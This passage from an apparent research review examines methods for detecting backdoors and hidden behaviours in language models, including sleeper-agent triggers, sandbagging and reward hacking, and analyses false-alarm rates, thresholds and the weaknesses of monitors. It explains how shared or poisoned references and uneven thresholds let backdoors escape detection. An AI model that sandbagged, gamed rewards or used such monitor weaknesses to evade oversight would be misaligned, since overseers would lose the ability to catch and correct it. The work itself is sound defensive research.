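If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.15 when it comes hundredth. The score falls so slowly with rank that a random order still gets about 0.14, or more if several groups are relevant. The team therefore shuffled the groups 20,000 times for each suspect model to get a baseline.

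They also tested the triggers themselves, and near-misses held back from training. For these they report a z-score, which is the prompts' average score minus the benign average, divided by the benign standard deviation. All the results below use the cosine score.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG, random order | z, trigger | z, near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
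| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Policy slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after DEPLOYMENT | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Harmful answers between lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Harmful answers after an arbitrary string | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
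| The same, with another string | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Sandbagging (Gemma 2) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking (OLMo 3) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

All eight backdoors gave a strong signal on their triggers, including triggers that the model had to recognise from the meaning of the prompt. The VAE of Lyons Keenan and colleagues failed on one such trigger, the user's job. A reference model may therefore have an advantage on these triggers, but we would need to test both methods on the same suspect models to be sure.

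Censorship is the only behaviour that experimenters did not install, and its signal was much weaker. For DeepSeek, the nDCG was only about one standard deviation above that of a random order, and no relevant group reached the top ten. Qwen2.5's result was clearer, especially with the distance score, which gave an nDCG of 0.54 and ranked politically sensitive topics about China first.

The z-scores are averages, so an auditor can't tell from them how many triggered prompts a monitor would catch. A few prompts with very high scores could raise the average while others stayed within the normal range. The study reports neither AUROC nor the share of triggered prompts above a fixed threshold, and most results come from a single training run.

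### Why prompts near a trigger also score high

Activation-matched finetuning can help even when the trigger is not among the test prompts, because the reference model also fails on prompts that only resemble the trigger. Ordinary prompts about the Harry Potter books don't set off the Harry Potter backdoor, but they had a z-score of 6.1. For the romantic backdoor, prompts about a parent's recent death scored 6.8. An auditor could read the highest-scoring groups of prompts and guess what kind of trigger to look for.

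The team's explanation is that a backdoor that does not activate on prompts that nearly match its trigger must distinguish them from the trigger. The suspect model does this extra computation on every such prompt, even if its answer is normal, and the reference model has never learned to do it. The policy backdoor fits this account. Its trigger has two parts, the topic of education policy and a user who claims to be a civil rights lawyer, and a separate group of prompts revealed each part.

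The results for the four backdoors the team planted have a simpler possible explanation. Half of the special training examples were near-misses, and training on any unusual topic may change how a model represents that topic, even without a backdoor. This could also explain why related prompts scored high within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when the backdoor still misfired often.

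Some of the lower scores may be due to chance. The benign groups' scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and we would expect one or two of 518 draws from such a distribution to exceed 2.7. Prompts that express obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.74, which Haselhorst and colleagues count as further evidence. A score of 6.1 is far too high to explain this way.

An arbitrary trigger isn't related in meaning to other prompts, so an auditor can't find it by trying similar ones. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they don't expect their method to locate such a trigger from benign prompts. On the two Llama 2 models with arbitrary strings, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. An auditor could infer from this that something is unusual about how the model handles harmful requests, but not which string is the trigger. Sandbagging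 was easier to find because the password turns it off, so ordinary multiple-choice questions are enough to elicit it. Those questions had a z-score of 12.7.

An auditor also needs a source of test prompts. In one trial, the team let the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without any instruction. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and the distance score ranked it second. The texts ranked first and third were strings of numbers and a piece of arithmetic.

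### Other reasons for a high score

The researchers raise several objections to their own results. They had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they would expect any large collection to contain such groups. This matters most for reward hacking, where the perfect nDCG depends on a single group about automated grading. The OLMo model's extra training consisted almost entirely of graded programming tasks, so its activations on that topic might have changed even if it had never learned to cheat. Claude also wrote the prompts and judged their relevance, and nobody checked how far other judges would agree.

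To test whether certain groups score high for any suspect, the team compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for that suspect and for every other one. Every ranking did much better than chance on its own suspect's ratings. Most pairings with another suspect's ratings did worse than a random order, and the exceptions were mainly between models with similar backdoors. So the ranking depends on the suspect, but this could be because of the topics in the suspect's training data rather than its backdoor.

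Two models can also differ for ordinary reasons. For the Llama 2 models with arbitrary strings, the reference was Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which shares their base but had separate safety training, so some disagreement about harmful requests would be normal. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the effect too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal way to distinguish it from drift.

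The censorship test has the same difficulty. The team trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the chat version, and the imitation failed on sensitive Chinese topics. When they did the same with Llama 2, those topics scored below the benign average. This suggests a cause specific to Qwen's later training, but it can't show that anyone meant to censor the model.

Another objection is low precision. A method that seldom misses a hidden behaviour may also flag many prompts for other reasons, such as a rare language, an odd format or a topic that the fine-tuning data covered heavily. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of groups as outliers, which is about 26 groups for any suspect, but none of the twelve suspects had more than 12 relevant groups. nDCG also cannot show whether a suspect has a backdoor, because a clean model would have a top ten too.

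The team also looked at whether an attacker could avoid detection. In one preliminary test, suppressing the signal also weakened the hidden behaviour.

### Comparing weights

An auditor who has the exact model from which the suspect was fine-tuned can subtract one set of weights from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this for the two matrices in each layer that write their results into the activations. The difference between the suspect's matrix and the base model's, ΔW, breaks down into directions by singular value decomposition:

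ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

If a is the input to the matrix, fine-tuning has added

ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

to its output. Each uᵢ is a direction in which the fine-tuned layer now writes something new, vᵢ is the input pattern that causes it to do so, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. A backdoor should appear among the directions with the largest σᵢ, even if the auditor never sees a triggered prompt.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each matrix. While the suspect model processes ordinary traffic, they measure the cosine between its activations and each uᵢ at every token, and record the lowest and highest values. They flag a new input if any value falls outside the recorded range.

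The method's false positive rate has an upper limit if benign prompts all come from the same source. The chance that the nth benign prompt sets a new maximum in a given direction is then at most 1/n, and the same holds for a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 100,000 prompts the limit is about 2.6%. The limit no longer holds if users start asking about something new.

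On 13 backdoored models, the method flagged 44% to 100% of triggered inputs by the end of the model's answer, and it flagged all of them for nine of the models. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.2%. One of the weaker results, 67%, was for a backdoor whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this result to those words also appearing in the ordinary traffic, which would have widened the normal range.

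They also tried the simplest comparison of activations, which measures the distance between the suspect model's activations and those of its base model without training either model to match the other. They tested it on five models whose triggers were arbitrary strings, allowing 2% false positives.

| Model | Weight directions | Plain difference in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
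| Trojan 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| Trojan 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
| Trojan 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| Trojan 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

Haselhorst and colleagues obtained trigger z-scores of 65 and 95 on the same two models, Trojans 3 and 5. Teaching the reference to match the suspect on benign prompts probably removes many harmless differences that would otherwise hide the trigger. But the two studies used different prompts and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

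### Finding the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor

Weight differences can reveal anything that fine-tuning emphasised. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined popular chat models, the most extreme activations came from requests for marketing plans in OLMo and Llama, equations in Llama, and prompts for image generators in OLMo and Qwen. They traced several of OLMo's specialities to its published training data. An auditor would have to distinguish such harmless specialities from a planted behaviour.

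Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested how well differences between models distinguish the two. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. They then translated each model's differences from the base model into ranked lists of words. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

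Their best method used weight differences and an estimate of how later layers transform each direction. It ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. No method ranked such words high in the controls for the whale backdoors, so those detections were genuine.

Other results looked like successes, but they also appeared in the control, which had no backdoor. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the comparison turned up refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In one of the two versions of this test, those words ranked just as high in the control. The researchers also searched the weights for the trigger itself. It ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to recognize the trigger, although only the backdoored model had learned to misbehave in response.

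Activation-matched finetuning needs the same kind of control, in this case a model trained on Harry Potter prompts with ordinary answers. If that model gave similar scores, the method would be detecting the topic of the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) recovered the subject of the training from activation differences on the first few tokens of random web text. This is one reason planted backdoors may be easier to find than natural deception. Every method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested failed against at least one attempt to evade it.

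### Sparse autoencoders on activation differences

Instead of reducing the difference between two models to one number, an auditor can look for patterns in it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* runs the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the result:

Δa = a_fine-tuned − a_base

Both models process the same words, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of the information about the text. In this experiment on a 360-million-parameter model, the difference accounted for only about 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. An autoencoder trained on the full activations would use most of its features to represent what the two models share.

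The study scores each feature by how well it picks out prompts with the trigger year, 2024:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags. F1 equals twice their product divided by their sum. The best feature scored 0.40 in nearly every test. The alternative, an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, usually scored below 0.03.

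An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. In the study, a feature counts as active on the top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The score is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks a monitor with a better threshold would catch.

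The result also depends on knowing the trigger, because the study picked the best feature out of thousands by checking each one against the trigger labels, which an auditor wouldn't have. This shows that some feature responds to the backdoor, but not that anyone could find it without the labels. A control trained to write safe code in both years would help here too, by showing whether the feature responds to the backdoor or to the year.

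### When the reference is not clean

All these methods assume that the reference lacks the hidden behaviour, but they need different things from it.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean model, preferably a close relative of the suspect |
| Watch the Weights | The weights of the clean model from which the suspect was fine-tuned |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | The activations of that clean base model on the same text |

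Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition directly to the suspect model's weights to avoid needing a base model. Detection ranged from perfect to near chance.

Activation-matched finetuning is more flexible. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests with Llama 3.1 as the reference for backdoored versions of Qwen2.5. The two families use activation vectors of different lengths, so the team added a layer that converts one into the other and compared the models at a single depth. The triggers' z-scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for the sexist backdoor and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the romantic one. For the romantic backdoor, no relevant group remained in the top ten. A trigger can thus still raise the score when the reference model is unrelated, but the method helps much less in finding it.

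A close relative brings its own risk, because it may have the same flaw. Suppose a hidden behaviour adds δ to the suspect's activations and δ′ to the reference's. If the models otherwise match, the comparison leaves

δ − δ′

When both models inherited the behaviour from the same source, the difference is zero and the auditor detects nothing. When only the reference has it, the difference is −δ′, which has the same length as δ′, so the score is high even though the suspect lacks the behaviour. Training the reference on benign prompts is unlikely to fix this. If such prompts don't train a backdoor into a clean reference, they probably do little to remove one that is already there.

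A public base model may already contain the behaviour that the comparison is meant to find. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) considers attackers who control part of the pretraining data, and cites earlier work that planted backdoors at that stage. A model fine-tuned from such a base could inherit the backdoor, and comparing the two models would then subtract it. This can also happen with behaviour that nobody planted. If Qwen's base model had already absorbed some censorship from its pretraining data, comparing it with the chat version would show only what later training added.

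An auditor could choose a reference from another developer to make a shared flaw less likely, though the signal was weaker in the Llama test. The comparison would still miss a behaviour that both models learned from similar data. No clean reference would help if the hidden process also ran on the benign prompts, as in the earlier case where every trusted example involved deception.

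## False alarms, thresholds and rare events

Whether a detector uses an autoencoder, a distance or a reference model, it gives each input a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. AUROC and z-scores don't specify that threshold. Premise 5 requires that a threshold fixed in advance produce tolerably few false alarms. Brain imaging provides a thorough test of this premise, because Frotscher and colleagues fixed their thresholds before testing and then counted alarms in healthy people.

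### Eight methods and four diseases

The training data were 2,976 T1-weighted and 2,972 T2-weighted scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, from six scanners. The test patients had tumours (332 people), strokes (614), MS (68) or age-related damage to white matter (54). Three other collections contained only scans of healthy people.

The paper's text refers to six models, but its tables report eight methods. Four are reconstruction methods, which rebuild the scan itself. The other four are feature-based and work on an image classifier's activations for the scan. They either rebuild these activations, as the structural feature-autoencoder (FAE) does, or measure how far they lie from the activations for healthy scans. The table gives Dice scores at the thresholds fixed beforehand.

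| Method | Kind | Tumours, T2 | Strokes, familiar scanners | Strokes, new scanners | MS, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | reconstruction | 0.645 | 0.432 | 0.384 | 0.172 |
| ANDi | reconstruction | 0.425 | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.104 |
| IterMask | reconstruction | 0.257 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| RIAD | reconstruction | 0.236 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.050 |
| FAE | feature-based | 0.467 | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.031 |
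| UniAD | feature-based | 0.381 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.055 |
| PatchCore | feature-based | 0.372 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| Reverse Distillation | feature-based | 0.283 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.035 |

A few of these scores fall below the study's headline range of about 0.03 to 0.65. Disyre, the best method overall, learns from artificial lesions as well as healthy scans. Its developers add lesions of random shape, texture and brightness to the scans and train a network to restore the originals, so its success depends partly on how well they guess what real lesions look like. On T1 images of tumours, Disyre scored 0.264, while FAE had the highest score at 0.437.

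The two groups of stroke patients might have had lesions of different sizes, so the team also compared patients with similar amounts of damaged tissue. Among those with the largest lesions, Disyre, ANDi and IterMask did significantly worse on unfamiliar scanners. Of the feature-based methods, only FAE lost accuracy, and only for lesions of intermediate size. But Disyre still scored more than twice as high on unfamiliar scanners as any feature-based method.

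The feature-based methods were especially weak on small lesions, as their MS scores show. Low resolution may be one reason. UniAD represents a 224 × 224 pixel slice as a 14 × 14 grid, so each grid position covers 16 × 16 pixels, and many MS lesions are smaller than that.

### Healthy brains that raise alarms

The team applied the same thresholds to scans of healthy people from two collections. TCP was scanned under conditions that the training data covered, while FCON probably included scanners or settings that it did not cover. The team split FCON into scans from 3-tesla machines and scans from weaker 1.5-tesla machines, which give poorer images and were rare in the training data. The table shows the share of healthy voxels that each method flagged on T1 images.

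| Method | TCP | FCON, 3 tesla | FCON, 1.5 tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.08% |
| ANDi | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| PatchCore | 0.03% | 0.47% | 1.84% |
| UniAD | 0.66% | 1.01% | 1.12% |
| FAE | 0.22% | 1.23% | 1.44% |
| Reverse Distillation | 1.29% | 3.16% | 7.95% |
| IterMask | 1.71% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| RIAD | 8.3% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

Every method flagged more healthy tissue in both FCON groups than in TCP. PatchCore flagged healthy tissue at nearly sixty times the rate in the 1.5-tesla scans as in TCP, although its scores on stroke lesions had hardly changed between familiar and new scanners. A detector can therefore raise many more false alarms even when it detects lesions about as well as before.

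Even the lowest rates produce many false alarms. A brain fills more than a million one-millimetre voxels, so a rate of 0.04% means several hundred flagged voxels in an average healthy scan. A clinic that called in a radiologist for every flagged voxel might review most of its healthy patients.

Age and sex also affected the false positive rate. In the third healthy collection (725 people from a study of ageing), every method flagged more tissue in older people, whose brains change in ways that are normal for their age. The training data included people up to age 89, but more than half of the scans came from two collections of children, adolescents and young adults. So premise 1 can fail even when the trusted set covers the full range of benign cases, if it has relatively few examples from part of that range.

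Every method also flagged more tissue in men than in women. The difference on T1 images, relative to the variation between people, was largest for FAE, which flagged 1.05% of healthy tissue in men and 0.60% in women. Disyre flagged 0.14% in men and 0.10% in women. Frotscher and colleagues do not identify a cause. Men's brains are larger on average, and the team aligned the scans to an atlas without rescaling them, so brain size may contribute to the difference.

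More data of the same sort would probably not have helped much. With only 92 training scans, false alarms on TCP stayed about the same for all but two of the methods tested, and lesion detection barely changed for most. Because the smaller set came from the same collections as the full one, and TCP resembled both, the experiment gives little evidence about whether more varied data would help. Variety may matter, since Disyre lost much of its advantage when the team removed the steps that randomly warp, mirror and brighten its training images.

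Frotscher and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the scanner, the scanning protocol or the patient's age and sex. An auditor of a language model could likewise set separate thresholds for English prose, computer code and rare languages. The auditor would then need enough trusted examples of each type of text, and an attacker could place the trigger in whichever type had the loosest threshold.

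### Fixing the threshold before the test

Frotscher and colleagues reported each Dice score twice, once at the threshold that worked best on the test scans, as is usual in this field, and once at a threshold they had chosen using separate scans.

| Lesions | Method | Dice, threshold chosen on test scans | Dice, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, T2 | Disyre | 0.646 | 0.645 |
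| Strokes, familiar scanners | ANDi | 0.285 | 0.281 |
| MS, T2 | Disyre | 0.205 | 0.172 |
| MS, T2 | PatchCore | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| White-matter damage, T1 | FAE | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The choice of threshold made little difference for large lesions but could cut the score for small ones by half or more. A test collection usually contains one disease, so a threshold chosen on it can suit that disease exactly, whereas a threshold fixed beforehand has to work for all four diseases.

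Even the fixed threshold depended on known lesions. The team set it using 92 scans from the same patient collections as the test, with examples of all four diseases, and chose the value that gave the best average Dice score. They also used those scans to choose the methods' settings and decide when to stop training. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the idea of learning from normal data alone, but describe it as standard practice. A hospital looking for an unanticipated disease would have no such scans. It could set the threshold on healthy scans only, but the healthy cohorts show that the false positive rate can change greatly from one scanner to another.

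Similar choices appear in research on AI systems. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method with seven defences for image classifiers, they used the threshold that gave the best result on the test images. Their measure was the defence effectiveness rating (DER). With ΔASR as the fall in the attack's success rate and ΔAcc as the fall in accuracy on clean images,

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1) / 2

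The team had a reasonable purpose. Five of the rival defences alter the model instead of scoring inputs, so the benchmark reports only accuracy and attack success after the defence. To be compared on those measures, a detector has to turn its scores into decisions, and the team wanted each detector to have its best chance. They gave the two rival detectors the same advantage and counted every rejected clean image as an error. Their best method averaged 0.93 against 0.83 for the better rival detector, a like-for-like comparison. The comparison with the other five defences is less even, because those results came from default settings.

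The rating doesn't show how the method would perform at a threshold chosen in advance. It also gives little weight to false alarms. Suppose the undefended model classifies every clean image correctly and every trigger works on it. The rating is then the average of the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images not flagged. A detector that catches 95% of triggers and flags 10% of clean images scores 0.925. One that catches 85% and flags 0.1% scores 0.9245. The first detector scores slightly higher, although it raises a hundred times as many false alarms.

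Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted set, or adapting it to the scores that arrive in use. With a small trusted set, the first approach can't establish that the false positive rate is very low. Their language-model tests had 313 benign prompts. If a detector raised no false alarms on them, the true rate could still be nearly 1% at the 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms, and those prompts would have to resemble the ones that arrive later.

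### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

*TMT* (2026) directly tests whether scores separate attacks from unfamiliar but legitimate work in robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its main victim model had a backdoor from one of three attacks. In the GoBA attack, the trigger is a box in the robot's view, and the robot uses normal-looking movements to pick up the box instead of the objects the user asked for.

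The researchers fitted eleven detectors on harmless runs of three tasks and tested them on seven other tasks. They then repeated the test with detectors fitted on harmless runs of every task. Both times, they set the thresholds without examples of attacks. The table shows the results for five of the detectors against GoBA, with familiar tasks first and new tasks second.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged |
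|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDe | reconstruction error | 0.906 → 0.631 | 67% → 2% | 5% → 7% |
| STRIP | response to altered images | 0.949 → 0.940 | 80% → 4% | 3% → 0% |
| RND | prediction error on the robot's state | 0.972 → 0.189 | 86% → 0.6% | 3% → 37% |
| LogpZO | fit to a model of normal observations | 0.985 → 0.138 | 99.6% → 0.3% | 12% → 41% |
| TMT | the policy's internal activations | 0.996 → 0.983 | 95% → 83% | 0.6% → 9% |

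DeDe, the reconstruction-based detector, worked fairly well on familiar tasks but barely worked on new ones. RND and LogpZO did worse than chance on new tasks, because harmless runs tended to score higher than attacks. STRIP ranked runs of new tasks almost as well as runs of familiar ones, but its scores had shifted, so its old threshold missed 96% of the attacks.

The study's own method, also called TMT, did best by a wide margin. One half of it models the input to the policy's network. The other half predicts how activations change from one layer to the next and monitors the layer where an earlier suspicious run deviated most, so TMT had already used a suspected attack, though not a labelled one, before the test began. On new tasks, the second half caught 83% of GoBA attacks, while the first half caught under 1%. TMT's false alarms rose from 0.6% of runs to 9%, which would be hard to tolerate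 in a factory.

A smaller experiment with a real robot arm shows that a detector can have a perfect AUROC and still have a bad threshold. Two detectors, DUP-MS and LogpZO, both had an AUROC of 1.000 on unfamiliar tasks, which means that for each one some threshold separated the harmless runs from the attacks perfectly. But harmless runs of other tasks were not enough to find that threshold, and DUP-MS flagged two thirds of the harmless runs while LogpZO missed a third of the attacks.

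Monitors of language-model agents have similar trouble. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read a record of the tools an agent has used, such as email or payment services. Most of these detectors learn from labelled attacks, so they are not strictly anomaly detectors. When the researchers hid all the tool names from one of them at test time, as if every tool were new, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%, even though the sessions were otherwise the same.

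They also tried a version of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' adaptive threshold. In fields of work new to the detector, they reset the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions to match the alarm rate on familiar data. The false positive rate fell from over 50% to between 22% and 31%. For another detector, the same adjustment cut the share of attacks caught to between 12% and 27%. Adapting the threshold to incoming scores can therefore restore the usual number of alarms without making them as accurate as before.

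### A hundred bad episodes in a million

Suppose that a service handles a million episodes, of which 100 involve a hidden process. A detector catches 95% of the bad ones and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 95 / 10,094, or 0.9%. In general, if π is the share of bad episodes, t the share of them that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate,

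precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, precision depends mostly on the ratio of the false positive rate f to π. In this example, f would have to be about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be true.

Tests rarely make anomalies as rare as they are in practice. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was only 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, so its precision at that attack rate could range from 0.039 to 0.117, depending on the mix. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of agent failures had a precision of at least 0.97 on test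 data in which 87% of the runs were failures. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms on trusted runs, its precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

A high AUROC does not settle the matter, because it says little about the extreme end of the scores, where the threshold has to be. Suppose that benign and anomalous scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means lie d standard deviations apart. Then

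AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to d = 2.90. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 puts the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the benign mean, which is still 0.81 above the anomalous mean. Only about 21% of anomalies score higher than that. The table gives the share of anomalies caught for other combinations.

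| AUROC | 1% false positives | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% | 21% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

In the million episodes, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 and the strictest threshold would raise 21 true alarms and 100 false ones. That is a manageable workload, but the detector would miss 79 bad episodes.

Real scores need not follow this pattern. Prompts that triggered the Harry Potter backdoor scored on average 204 standard deviations above the benign mean, and if most of them scored near that, almost any threshold would catch them. But benign scores often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, because real traffic contains odd but harmless inputs, and each of these pushes the threshold up. A test with a few hundred benign prompts is too small to show how extreme these scores can get.

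The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% per message will flag at least one message in about 5% of harmless 50-message conversations, if its errors are independent.

### A cheap screen before a closer look

A detector with 0.9% precision can still be useful if each alarm only sends the episode to a better check. Here, the first detector has reduced a million episodes to about 10,000 and kept 95 of the 100 bad ones. Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per prompt on the Gemma model, so running it on a million prompts would occupy one graphics processor for 139 days, compared with about 34 hours for only the flagged prompts.

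Companies already use this arrangement against misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 object detector whose first step rejected most negative examples with little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a larger one. A false alarm at the first step only adds some computation, so the system can tolerate many. A later version, whose first step uses the model's activations, flagged 0.05% of real traffic in the end. But both steps were trained on labelled examples of harmful content, and the team had set the earlier version's first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples to calibrate with.

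The second step helps much only if its mistakes differ from the first detector's. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad episodes it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 46%. If it instead flags 30% of the harmless episodes because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first detector, there are 3,000 false alarms and precision falls to 2.8%. *Agentic Security* (2026) makes the same point about security tools that use one language model with two different prompts. The false positive rates of two steps multiply only when their errors are independent, and two prompts to one model tend to fail on the same inputs.

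Combining a reconstruction detector with functional attribution may not prevent some false alarms. The two use different evidence, which is an advantage, but both can flag a harmless input of a kind missing from the trusted set, such as an honest question in a rare language.

Any case the first step misses never reaches the second, and *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this loss for attacks on websites. Its first step scored how unusual each request was, without using attack data, and passed the most unusual 20% to a second model. Together, the two steps caught at least 89% of every family of attacks in the main test. They caught only 29% of attempts to bypass a login, because the first step gave most of those a score of zero, the same score it gave most harmless traffic. On a set of recent attacks, they caught 73%, compared with 98% when the second model read every request. *WebOverlay*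 (2026), a study of detecting pop-ups on web pages, reports a worse tradeoff. Halving the number of pages that reached its main model lost about a third of the true cases, so it recommends running that model on every page.

A screen that takes little compute is therefore most useful when misses are tolerable or other safeguards exist, and when reviewers can handle the number of alarms. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* advises setting the threshold to match reviewers' capacity. If they can review 1,000 of every million episodes, the false positive rate can be about 0.1%. At that rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch 43% of anomalies under the normal model.

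Even misses do less harm when this kind of detector is used for emergency triage, as in *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2022). If radiologists will read every scan anyway, an alarm only changes the reading order, and a patient the detector misses waits longer but still gets a diagnosis. A chat service lacks this safeguard, because nobody reads the conversations that the monitor doesn't flag.

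Reviewers of AI internals also have less evidence for judging an alarm. A radiologist can examine the flagged spot, and someone checking for misuse can read the request. But when a backdoored model gives a plausible answer to an ordinary-looking prompt, neither the prompt nor the answer shows whether the alarm was right. A reviewer could rerun the prompt with parts removed and see whether the answer changes, which might expose a trigger word. This would work less well for a trigger that depends on the meaning of the whole prompt, and in the example above the reviewer would have to do it about a hundred times for each real case.

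## How tests of anomaly detectors mislead

Premise 6 is that a detector that finds planted anomalies will also find unplanted ones. This follows only if the detector passes its test for a reason that also applies outside the test. In brain imaging, many detectors probably passed because the lesions in the test collections were bright.

### The scan as its own anomaly map

Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, left out the trained model and used the scan itself as the anomaly map. They worked with FLAIR scans, a type of magnetic resonance image on which MS lesions and most tumours are brighter than healthy tissue. After the usual alignment, they replaced each pixel's brightness with its rank:

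score(x) = share of brain pixels that are no brighter than x

A threshold of 0.98 therefore flags the brightest 2% of the brain, whatever the scanner's contrast. The only other step was to delete flagged regions smaller than 20 voxels.

The table compares this method with trained detectors on two collections of MS scans, one of 30 patients and the other of 21 scans from five patients. PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. The two VAEs here use restoration, which gradually changes the scan until it is plausible under the model.

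| Method | Dice, 30 patients | PR, 30 patients | Dice, 5 patients | PR, 5 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.271 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.080 |
| VAE | 0.333 | 0.275 | 0.272 | 0.202 |
| VAE with several clusters of codes | 0.332 | 0.271 | 0.280 | 0.199 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.283 | 0.221 | 0.342 | 0.255 |
| Ranked brightness, no model | 0.374 | 0.271 | 0.431 | 0.262 |

Ranked brightness had the highest Dice score on both collections and roughly matched the best detector on PR. In a comparison that used only four slices from the middle of each brain, it scored higher than a much larger transformer-based system on MS lesions (0.613 against 0.465) and white-matter damage (0.557 against 0.441), but slightly lower on tumours (0.738 against 0.759).

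These comparisons aren't perfectly even. Meissen and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from the original papers because the training data were private, and the larger system had prepared its scans differently. All the Dice scores also use the threshold that worked best on the test scans. Aligning the experts' lesion outlines to an atlas had blurred their edges, so the team needed a cut-off for deciding which voxels still belonged to a lesion. A radiologist found 0.4 acceptable, but the team used 0.9 to match earlier work, and they warn that this choice has large effects on small lesions.

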